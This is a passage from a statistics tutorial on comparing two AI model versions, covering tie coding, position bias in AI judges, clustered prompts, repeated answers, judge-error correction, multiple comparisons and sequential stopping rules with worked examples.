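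The way a site collects votes can also change the tie rate. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the rankings would include votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Arena leaves out comparisons in which the user skips the vote, so every vote from this source is decisive. Adding these votes lowers the overall share of ties even if the models stay the same. The votes also favoured the model on the left, and Arena corrects for this with an extra term in the ranking model.

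MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, from another arena, excludes ties from its win rates and shows the number of decisive votes for each pair of models, so readers can see how much data each rate is based on.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* scores a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, but gives "both bad" a 0, the same as a loss. This can make sense for recording whether a model satisfied the user, but it would be a mistake when comparing two versions. If 150 of the 400 ties in Example A were "both bad", the new version would score 0.455 and the old one 0.395, both below 0.5, so each would appear to lose to the other. The lab's page for *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a data set with the same number of items, uses only loss, tie and win.

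### Judging each pair in both orders

AI judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in larger judges. Four models summarised 200 news articles at a fixed length, and four AI judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs by picking the same position both times.

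DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most extreme case. When the article came before the summaries, it chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on only 1%. A team that always put the new version first would have seen it win about 76% of comparisons even if the versions were equally good. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so a correction measured with one prompt layout may not work with another.

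Coding a verdict as a tie when it flips with the order of the answers loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers. The first verdict matched the reference 60–69% of the time on pairs where swapping the order did not change the preferred answer, but 47–51% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs where it did. The two answers in a flipped pair may still differ in quality. Zarei and colleagues found that the summaries in flipped pairs were barely more similar to each other than those in consistent pairs.

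Two verdicts on one prompt should give one paired judgment:

| The two verdicts | Code for a sign test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| New version, both times | win | +1 |
| Old version, both times | loss | −1 |
| The same position, both times | tie | 0 |
| Tie, both times | tie | 0 |
| New version once, tie once | tie | +½ |
| Old version once, tie once | tie | −½ |

The coding of the last two rows is a choice that can greatly change the decisive rate, because counting a tie plus a preference as a win or loss is also reasonable. With a tie option and the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same winner in both orders on 48.2% of pairs, reversed itself on 12.8%, called a tie in exactly one order on 26.4% and called a tie in both on the rest. The decisive rate is 48% under the table's coding and 75% if a tie plus a preference counts as decisive. Averaging avoids this choice, but, as with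 other graded scores, ψ − δ² no longer gives the variance.

For judges that also report the strength of a preference, *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the preference for an answer from the preference for a position. It scores each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). With the new version first, the score is q + b, where q is the preference for the new version and b the preference for the first position. After the swap it is −q + b. Hence

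q = (first score − swapped score) / 2 and b = (first score + swapped score) / 2

Suppose the judge calls the new version much better when it comes first (+2) and the old version slightly better when that comes first (+1). Then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so most of the apparent preference came from position. The method assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced, and its estimates can be distorted near the ends of the scale.

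Judging in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. An alternative is to judge each prompt once, with the new version first on a randomly chosen half of the prompts. Position bias then cancels on average, but each pair that would have flipped becomes a random win or loss. Suppose the judge must choose a winner, 30% of pairs flip and the new version leads by 4 points. For 80% power, judging once needs about 4,900 prompts and the same number of calls, while judging in both orders needs about 3,430 prompts but 6,850 calls. By this calculation, judging in both orders saves calls only if more than half of all pairs flip. It is still the better choice when prompts are scarce or the models' answers cost more than the judging, and it also lets you measure the position bias.

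A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same pair again in the same order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the flip rate across these repeats as one minus the share of the most common verdict. If ten repeats give six votes for one answer, three ties and one vote for the other, the flip rate is 0.4. Repeating a small sample of comparisons in a fixed order lets a team estimate how much of the disagreement between orders is random.

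### Choosing a tie rule

Human judges should usually have a tie option. Without one, if people who have no preference choose at random, the number of judgments needed in Example A rises from 1,300 to about 2,170. The increase is smaller, to about 1,530, under Rao and Kupper's model, which assumes that a forced choice still reflects a faint preference.

The evidence on whether a tie option helps AI judges is mixed. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option to a simple request for the better summary made judges disagree with themselves more often when the summaries were shown in the opposite order, in six of eight settings. But their measure counts a switch from a preference to a tie as heavily as a complete reversal, which adds four times as much order-related variance to the average score. Judged by that variance, the option helped GPT-5-mini in the article-first setting, where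 disagreement rose from 27% to 39% but the variance fell from 0.27 to 0.19. It made DeepSeek-V3.1 worse in the same setting. That judge almost never chose "Equal", but its reversals rose from 53% to 70%.

Zarei and colleagues had more success when they also made the judge analyse each summary in writing before comparing them on separate criteria such as coherence. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. But judges then picked a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The study had no human labels, so we don't know whether the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

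Before relying on an AI judge's ties, a team can test it on pairs of identical answers. In *The Format is the Filter*, a DeepSeek judge correctly called a tie in 95.8% of such comparisons. A judge that calls everything a tie would also pass, so the team also needs pairs in which people agree that one answer is better. If formatting sways the judge's decisions, removing it first may work better than telling the judge to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues had a model reduce both answers to a plain record of their content before judging. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, although the extra step used about four times as many tokens.

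"Both good" and "both bad" should be separate options, even though both count as zero in the test. If nearly all the ties in Example A were "both good", harder prompts would separate the versions better, but δ would then apply to those prompts and not to ordinary requests. If nearly all were "both bad", the new version would be failing on up to 40% of prompts, and you couldn't tell this from the 6-point lead.

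The team should fix the tie rule, like the choice of test, before seeing any results, because changing the rule alone moved the p-value from 0.058 to 0.007 in the example with strong and slight preferences. The written rule should include the judge's exact instructions, any score threshold, and how to code flips and one-sided ties. If the instructions have to change partway through, the judge should rejudge the earlier prompts with the new instructions. Keeping the raw verdicts from both orders lets others apply a different coding later.

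## Dependent prompts, repeated answers, imperfect judges and many comparisons

The sample sizes given so far assume that the prompts are unrelated, each version answers every prompt once, the judge makes no mistakes, and the team makes only one comparison. When one of these assumptions fails, 1,000 judgments may be only as informative as a few hundred, or may appear to be strong evidence for the wrong version.

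| Problem | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Related prompts | Wins and losses bunch together by document, user or template | Calculate the standard error from whole groups |
| Repeated answers treated as new prompts | N grows but the number of different prompts does not | Average within each prompt, then compare prompts |
| Judge error | People disagree with the judge, perhaps more often in one version's favour | Correct the result with human labels |
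| Many comparisons | The reported result is one of many, or the best of many | Use a stricter threshold, and retest the winner on fresh prompts |

### Related prompts

Prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or several requests from one user. If the new version handles a certain document well, it will tend to win on most of the questions about it, so the fifth win adds less evidence than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the number of judgments needed:

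design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of prompts per group. The intraclass correlation, ICC, is the correlation between the paired differences (+1, 0 or −1) of two prompts from the same group. Grouping does not reduce the effective sample size when the ICC is 0, but each group counts as only one prompt when it is 1.

Suppose the prompts in Example A came from 200 users who sent five each, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the 1,000 judgments provide about as much information as 560 independent ones. Dividing z by √1.8 lowers it from 2.45 to 1.83, and p rises from 0.014 to 0.068. The number of judgments needed for 80% power rises from 1,300 to about 2,340.

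Dependence between prompts reduces precision less when each group of related prompts is smaller. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan a test of whether models treat social groups in Iraq alike, using 100 pairs of prompts, with two pairs per template and an assumed ICC of 0.3. The resulting design effect of 1.3 raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations.

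The ICC has to be calculated from the paired differences, because a single model's scores are usually more strongly clustered and pairing cancels part of that dependence. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks 1.1 to 3 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.9, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

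A team can allow for groups without estimating the ICC:

1. Score each prompt +1, 0 or −1 and subtract the average, δ.
2. Add up the results within each group.
3. Square the group totals and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts. This is the clustered standard error of δ.

A bootstrap that redraws whole groups gives a similar answer. Neither method is reliable with only a handful of groups.

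### When subjects count as groups

Kotawala applied the design effect to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups with an average of 859 questions each. The median ICC was only 0.001, but in groups that large it gives a design effect of about 1.9. Adjusting for this, the benchmark had too few questions to resolve the gap between six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking, up from four. For the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, which were 6.6 points apart, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

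That correction is right if the 14 subjects are a random sample of a larger set and the claim extends to subjects outside the benchmark. The gap between the fourth and fifth models varied a lot across subjects, so a different 14 subjects could give a different average. Adding questions in the same subjects would hardly help. About 1,200 questions would be enough, but they would have to come from 24 subjects, with 50 questions each.

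If the claim covers only these 14 subjects, they are fixed strata. Every repetition of the evaluation would include all of them, so variation between subjects adds no chance error. The design effect therefore does not apply, and the requirement even falls slightly, to about 417.

MMLU-Pro's subjects are not a random sample, so a leaderboard for that benchmark can reasonably treat them as fixed. Kotawala presents the correction as a sensitivity analysis, and its result depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half leaves five of the nine pairs unresolved, and random groups leave four. Grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty leaves all nine unresolved, but these groups are a poor choice because Kotawala defined difficulty by the same ten models' scores.

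A team should define its groups by how it collected the prompts. Users, documents, conversations and templates are nearly always a sample from a larger set, while the languages a product supports are usually a fixed list.

### Repeated answers

Both versions may answer the same prompt differently each time, and two raters may disagree about the same answers. If each version answers every prompt K times and M different raters judge each pair of answers, then

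variance of the estimated δ = (P + S/K + R/(KM)) / N

- P is the variance between prompts in the versions' true difference.
- S is the variance from sampling the two versions' answers.
- R is the variance between raters who judge the same answers.

Only new prompts reduce all three parts. However many answers and raters there are, the variance cannot fall below P/N.

Miller gave this formula without the rater part in 2024. In one worked example, Miller sets P to 1/9, but the example's assumptions (variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12. With the corrected value, going from one answer per question to ten on 198 questions lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 12.9 to 6.8 points, rather than from 13.2 to 7.5. Miller's sample-size example then requires about 730 questions instead of 969.

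For right-or-wrong scores, S is easy to estimate. The team runs each version twice on the same prompts and finds the share of scores that change. The average of the two shares is S, and P is what remains of ψ − δ². The table shows two possibilities for Example B:

| Scores that change on a rerun | P | S | Variance with one answer | Variance with four answers | Same precision as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
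| 1.3% | 0.107 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 9% more questions |
| 8% | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.060 | twice as many questions |

At the 1.3% rate that Kübler and colleagues measured, repeating questions is nearly useless. At 8%, answering each of 1,000 questions four times is as good as adding 1,000 more questions, but each version has to produce 4,000 answers instead of 2,000. So if good questions are free, one answer to each is always the best use of a budget.

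Good prompts are often expensive, though. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of answers for a single model. The same reasoning for a pair gives

best K = √(S × cost of a prompt / (P × cost of one more answer from each version))

In the 8% case, four answers are best if a new prompt costs about eight times as much as another pair of answers.

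### How much repetition helps in practice

Published measurements seem to disagree about how much repeated answers help. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

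Wang found that in paired comparisons the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models have to differ by about 8 points to reach significance in a paired test with one answer per question. Averaging over many answers per question reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

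Most of the conflict comes from the difference between scoring one model and comparing two. In Zhou and colleagues' median case, the sampling variance is about a third of the prompt variance. If two such models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, pairing removes nine tenths of the prompt variance, but the sampling variances still add up. Sampling then contributes 3.4 times as much variance as the prompts do, and repeating each prompt without limit would narrow the interval for the difference by about half.

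The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 where they could. Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, and found that the total noise was about the same at both, but most of it was sampling noise at 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can therefore turn sampling noise, which averaging repeated answers would remove, into prompt noise, which remains. Miller had warned against this with a hypothetical example in which a temperature of zero triples the prompt variance.

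Open-ended tasks may behave differently again. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated sampling accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance when models listed uses for plastic bottles. A short pilot with two or three answers per prompt is a better guide than any of these figures.

### Thirty-six tasks, however many attempts

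Treating repeated answers as new prompts can seriously misstate the uncertainty in a result. Zhou and colleagues show that pooling five runs on 99 problems as if they were 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about only those 99 problems, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) shows how having few prompts can limit a large experiment. The study compared two formats for giving a model feedback on its code, which raises the same statistical problem as comparing two versions. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times in each format, giving 468 pairs per model. For one model, the differences in correctness had a within-task ICC of 0.95 and a design effect of 12.4, so its 468 pairs gave about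 as much information as 38 independent pairs. Making 13 attempts per task instead of one reduced the variance by less than 5%.

Lamberti therefore averaged the attempts within each task and tested the 36 averages. The minimum detectable effect for that model was 21 points. Halving it would have taken about 144 tasks, because more attempts per task would have barely changed it. An earlier planning calculation, based on the assumption that pairs were independent, gave a sample size of only 72 pairs per model. The effective number of independent tasks may be even lower than 36, since the tasks came from related templates and only 26 of the 129 feedback comments were distinct.

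### Several raters

Adding a second rater for each prompt reduces only the part of the variance that comes from disagreement between raters. Suppose that part is half of the variance in Example A. Two raters for each of the 1,000 prompts would then give the same precision as one rater for each of about 1,330 prompts, but would require 2,000 ratings instead of 1,330. New prompts are therefore a better use of money unless the prompts or their answers are expensive to produce.

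When the number of prompts is fixed, more raters may be the only option. *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, a simulation study from 2023, found that comparing two similar models takes more raters than researchers typically use.

The formula also assumes that different raters judge different prompts. If the same three people judge everything, their shared preferences affect every prompt, and neither more prompts nor more answers will average them out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes random parts of the error, which shrink with averaging, from fixed choices such as the scoring method, which do not. An AI judge is also a fixed choice. The paper recommends trying several scoring methods and reporting how much the result changes.

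### Random judge errors

Suppose a judge reverses 10% of its preferences, regardless of which version is better. A tenth of the wins become losses and a tenth of the losses become wins, so δ shrinks to 80% of its true value. The decisive rate stays the same, so the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56.

The damage is greater when the judge marks each answer right or wrong separately, because its mistakes also turn ties into false decisive pairs. In Example B, a 10% error rate on each answer would lower δ from 2 points to 1.6 and raise the decisive rate from 12% to about 26%. The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power:

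| Judge's error rate | Example A (reversed preferences) | Example B (mismarked answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,300 | 2,350 |
| 5% | 1,610 | 4,650 |
| 10% | 2,040 | 7,870 |
| 20% | 3,630 | 19,800 |

The last column assumes that the judge's mistakes on the two answers are independent. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both, some of the errors cancel and the increase is smaller. Either way, random errors don't raise the false positive rate, because they favour each version equally often if the versions are equally good.

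### Bias towards one version

A judge may instead prefer one version's style, such as its longer answers. Suppose two versions are equally good, 60% of pairs are decisive, and the judge's preference adds 3 points to the new version's lead. The test should wrongly declare the new version better only 2.5% of the time, but it does so about 23% of the time with 1,000 prompts, 49% with 2,500, and 97% with 10,000. The error rate rises with more data because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays at 3 points.

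A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still report a significant difference where the raters would find none. If people would record 300 wins, 300 losses and 400 ties, and the judge differs only in calling 50 of the losses ties, it agrees with people on 95% of the prompts. Yet its 300 wins and 250 losses give a p-value of 0.033.

Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because the test can detect even a small bias when the judge has little random error. Arawjo also shows how a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding, despite a held-out validation set and two human raters.

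Judge bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark answers to MMLU-Pro questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when Mistral Large was the judge, Gemma 3 scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). It still scored 11.5 points lower when the judge was Gemma 4 31B, a model from its own family. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, yet both judges gave Qwen a significant lead.

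### Correcting a judge with human labels

One correction uses two error rates estimated from human labels. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

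If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity marks 74% of answers right, the corrected accuracy is 0.54/0.70, or about 77%.

Using one estimate of these rates for both versions reverses the shrinkage from random errors, but it magnifies any bias and can never change which version is ahead. This is because the corrected difference is the judged difference divided by the denominator, which is positive for any judge better than chance. With shared rates, Fiedler's estimate for biology went from 12.7 to 33 points in the wrong direction.

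The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a low value is a useful warning sign. For Mistral Large in biology, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so using the same correction for both made no sense.

Prediction-powered inference, a more robust method, uses human labels to estimate the bias in the comparison itself:

1. The AI judge scores every prompt, and the team averages the differences between the versions.
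2. People score a random sample of the same prompts.
3. On that sample, the team subtracts the judge's average difference from the human one.
4. The team adds the result to the average from step 1.

Suppose the judge's scores show a lead of 6 points overall. On the human-labelled sample, they show a lead of 7 points, but the human scores show only 4. The judge overstates the lead there by 3 points, so the corrected lead is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The confidence interval must include the uncertainty in this correction, which is often the largest component. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the judge less weight when its scores are poor predictors of human scores.

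The labelling can be expensive. Even if the AI judge scores an unlimited number of prompts, the number of human labels needed is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. In Example A, people would have to judge 1,300 prompts without the AI judge. With it, they would still have to judge 780 if ρ² is 0.4, the lowest value at which Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile, and 260 if ρ² is 0.8. A few dozen human labels can reveal a large bias in the judge, but they are too few to confirm a small difference between model versions.

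When a judge marks answers separately, each version needs its own human labels. This doubles the cost of labelling, and every later version needs new labels. In a side-by-side comparison, one human judgment covers both answers.

Correction does not always make a bad judge usable. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ removed the false lead, but the interval was more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that excluded the true value of 4.8. If the human labels show a judge is this poor, the team should find a better judge or rely on people.

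### Many comparisons

A team that compares two versions on 40 independent benchmarks at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false positive if the versions are equally good on all of them. Three standard corrections deal with this. Each starts from m p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni, at most a 5% chance of any false positive, and never finds fewer differences.
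- Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, to 5%.

Suppose six comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.20. Five are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm is a better default than Bonferroni for claims that could each trigger a decision. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for differences to follow up.

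A stricter threshold requires more data. For 40 comparisons, Bonferroni replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 3.23, which multiplies N by about 2.1. When Kotawala applied this correction to the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the number unresolved rose from 11 to 14. Holm's method increases N by at most the same factor. This factor multiplies the design effect, so detecting the lead in Example A with five prompts per user, as one of 40 comparisons, would take about 4,900 judgments instead of 1,300.

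The team can avoid most of this penalty by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as descriptive. Alseelawi and Aljumaily similarly correct within families of tests that they declared beforehand and make no confirmatory claims about single domains. Lamberti treats the results for each of six file sizes as descriptive because each size has only six tasks. Even if all six tasks at one size favoured the same format, Holm's correction for six sizes would raise the p-value from 0.031 to 0.19.

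If a new version must pass every test before release, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because one lucky result can't cause a false release. But the rule lowers power. With six independent tests at 80% power each, a version that should pass all six does so only 26% of the time. Checking a single comparison repeatedly as data arrive is a separate problem and needs a sequential test.

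### Picking the best checkpoint

Training produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and a team often releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the checkpoint's quality, because the highest score is likely to be due partly to luck.

Suppose that 20 checkpoints and the old version are all equally accurate, that any two of them disagree on 12% of questions, and that the evaluation has 1,000 questions. The best checkpoint will appear about 1.5 points better than the old version on average. With 100 checkpoints, the false lead would be about 1.9 points. An ordinary two-sided test would declare the best of the 20 significantly better than the old version about 21% of the time, instead of 2.5%. (Both calculations treat the luck of different checkpoints as independent. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are usually more alike,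 which reduces the exaggeration.)

Choosing the top-scoring checkpoint is still sensible when checkpoints really differ. If the real differences are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is real and the rest is luck.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and compare it with the old version on another. The second comparison is a single test of a model chosen beforehand, so its estimate is unbiased and its p-value needs no correction. The second set should be large enough to detect the smallest gain that matters. Rerunning the winner on the original prompts removes the luck in its answers but not the luck in which prompts were chosen. If the original prompts were clustered, the fresh ones should come from new users, documents or templates. If the winner fails and the team tries the runner-up on the second set, the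 team is using that set for selection, so it is no longer fresh.

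## Stopping early with planned looks and likelihood ratios

Judgments usually arrive in batches, so a team can test the running totals after each one and stop early if the new version is far ahead. Stopping after 400 prompts instead of 1,000 saves the cost of judging the other 600. But a team that tests at the 5% level after every batch, and stops at the first significant result, has a false positive rate well above 5%.

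Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the rates for two-sided tests at equal intervals, along with the stricter level that each test must use to keep the overall rate at 5%:

| Number of looks | False positive rate if every test uses 5% | Level per test that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
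| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the false positive rate is 53%, and a team that never stops looking is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even if the two versions are equally good. Five looks give a rate of 14%, compared with 23% for five tests on separate data. The rate is lower for repeated looks because each one reuses all the earlier data.

Example A's p-value of 0.014 is significant if the team planned a single test. If the team looked at the results after every 200 judgments, the p-value is only just below the required threshold of 0.0158, and if it looked after every 100, the result is not significant. The final counts are the same in all three cases, so readers need to know how often the team looked.

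Pocock applied the five-look rule to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look p was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with one test, but Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". In a survey described in the same paper, 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 trials for which a question about stopping rules was answered, 22 had none.

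### Planned looks

In a group sequential design, the team decides in advance when to look at the results and how strong the evidence must be to stop at each look. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall towards the usual z-score of 1.96.

The next table applies Pocock's thresholds and O'Brien and Fleming's to Example A, where the new version wins 33% of judgments and loses 27%. It assumes five looks, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. A fixed test needs 1,300 judgments. With five looks, the maximum number of judgments is 1.229 times as large under Pocock's thresholds and 1.028 times as large under O'Brien and Fleming's. The "stopped" columns show the chance of having found a significant difference by each look if the new version really leads by 6 points.

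| Look | Pocock: judgments | z needed | Stopped | O'Brien–Fleming: judgments | z needed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 2.41 | 15% | 268 | 4.56 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 640 | 2.41 | 36% | 536 | 3.23 | 8% |
| 3 | 960 | 2.41 | 55% | 804 | 2.63 | 34% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 2.41 | 69% | 1,072 | 2.28 | 61% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2.41 | 80% | 1,340 | 2.04 | 80% |

The average number of judgments depends on whether there is a difference to find:

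| Design | Maximum | Average if the true lead is 6 points | Average if the versions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Pocock | 1,600 | 1,040 | 1,560 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 1,340 | 1,060 | 1,330 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the team here stops at any look where one version is at least 58 wins ahead. The required lead stays constant because z is the lead divided by the square root of the number of decisive pairs, and the threshold for z falls in proportion as that square root grows. Under Pocock's rule, the required lead grows from 34 wins at the first look to 75 at the last.

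For this example, O'Brien–Fleming is clearly the better choice. It needs at most 40 more judgments than a fixed test and saves almost as many as Pocock's design when the new version is better. Pocock's design is better when the difference may be much larger than the team planned for. With a true lead of 12 points, Pocock's design has a 64% chance of stopping at its first look, after 320 judgments, while O'Brien–Fleming has the same chance of stopping by its second look, after 536.

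Medical statisticians mostly prefer late stopping too. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) describes O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds as the most common choice in trials with one outcome, because they allow an early stop only when the observed effect is large enough to make up for the small amount of data. A team that cares only about the average sample size would choose differently. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) searches for thresholds that minimise that average. In a simulation with three looks, its design used 4.49 of the 5 percentage points of allowed false positives at the first look, leaving only 0.51 for the later looks if the early data are unclear.

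The Haybittle–Peto rule is easier to remember. For three looks, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the rule's thresholds as 3 at the first two looks and 1.975 at the last.

### When the looks don't go to plan

These thresholds assume evenly spaced looks, but batches rarely finish on schedule. In 1983 Lan and DeMets introduced alpha spending, which treats the 5% false positive rate (alpha) as a budget. The team fixes in advance how much of the budget it may have spent by the time a given fraction t of the data is in, and software works out the threshold whenever a look takes place. *Group Sequential Sample Size for Comparing Two Survival Probabilities* (2026) gives a formula that imitates O'Brien–Fleming:

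alpha spent by t = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The formula spends about 0.2 points of the 5 by the time 40% of the data is in, 1.1 points by 60% and 2.8 points by 80%. (Some packages apply it to each side of the test separately, which spends slightly less early on.)

*Sequential Analysis* gives an example that uses a Pocock-type budget. Researchers planned to look after 66 of 198 participants but could not look until they had 76. The p-value threshold for that look rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253, and the threshold for the next look falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204. The same method works when a study collects more data than planned.

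Alpha spending requires the timing of each look to be independent of the results. A team that looks early because the new version seems to be winning can raise its false positive rate. Teams that want to look whenever they like need an anytime-valid method, such as one based on e-values or confidence sequences.

The team should also shuffle the prompts before it starts. Otherwise, if a benchmark lists all its mathematics questions first, an early look compares the versions on mathematics alone. The team should add related prompts in whole groups and use the clustered standard error at each look. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that stopping decisions can be invalid if items are chosen in response to earlier results or the model changes during the evaluation. A provider's update to a hosted model or AI judge halfway through would cause this problem.

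### Stopping because the result looks hopeless

The designs above save almost nothing when the versions are equal, because they stop early only for a significant difference. A futility rule also stops the evaluation when a significant result has become unlikely.

If the versions have equal wins at the third O'Brien–Fleming look, after 804 judgments, the new version would have to win 58 more of the remaining 536 than the old one to reach significance. If its true lead is 6 points, the chance of that, called the conditional power, is about 8%. Stopping at the third look unless the new version is ahead would cut the average number of judgments from 1,330 to about 1,070 when the versions are equally good. It would reduce the power by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

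Because the rule also stops when the old version is ahead, the team gives up the chance to show that the new version is worse. That is acceptable if the team would keep the old version whether the new one is worse or merely no better. Stopping because the new version appears harmful requires a separate rule.

A team can use beta spending to set a futility rule instead of choosing one by hand. Beta spending divides the allowed risk of missing a real difference among the looks. *Sequential Analysis* recommends making futility rules non-binding by calculating the significance thresholds as if those rules did not exist. The team can then override a futility rule and continue without raising its false positive rate.

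### The estimate after an early stop

A test that stops early for a significant difference tends to exaggerate it. In the Pocock design, a win at the first look requires an observed lead of at least 34 in 320 judgments, or 10.6 points, although the true lead in this example is 6 points. If the team mainly wants to measure the size of the gain, it should run all the prompts.

The usual 95% interval is also too narrow after several looks. A simple fix is to replace 1.96 in the formula with the threshold for that look. If Example A were the last of five Pocock looks, its interval would run from 0.1 to 11.9 points instead of 1.2 to 10.8. Packages such as rpact can also calculate adjusted estimates for some common designs. The chapter *Sequential Analysis*, which uses rpact, recommends reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

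Pocock advised some secrecy about interim results, because doctors who see an interesting but non-significant difference may behave differently for the rest of the trial. In an AI evaluation, a script can report only "continue" or "stop", so nobody is tempted to edit the prompts or the judge's instructions while the new version is behind.

### Wald's test on decisive pairs

A team can also test after every judgment with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The US authorities kept it secret because of the savings it offered, until Wald published *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Win-Vector's *Sequential Analysis* (2015) describes the version for matched pairs that Wald's 1947 book uses to compare two manufacturing processes. As in the sign test, only the decisive pairs count.

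To test a decisive win share of 50% against 55%, with 5% one-sided false positives and 80% power:

1. Set the upper bound at ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and the lower bound at ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.
2. Start a running total at zero and ignore every tie.
3. For each win, add ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095.
4. For each loss, add ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105.
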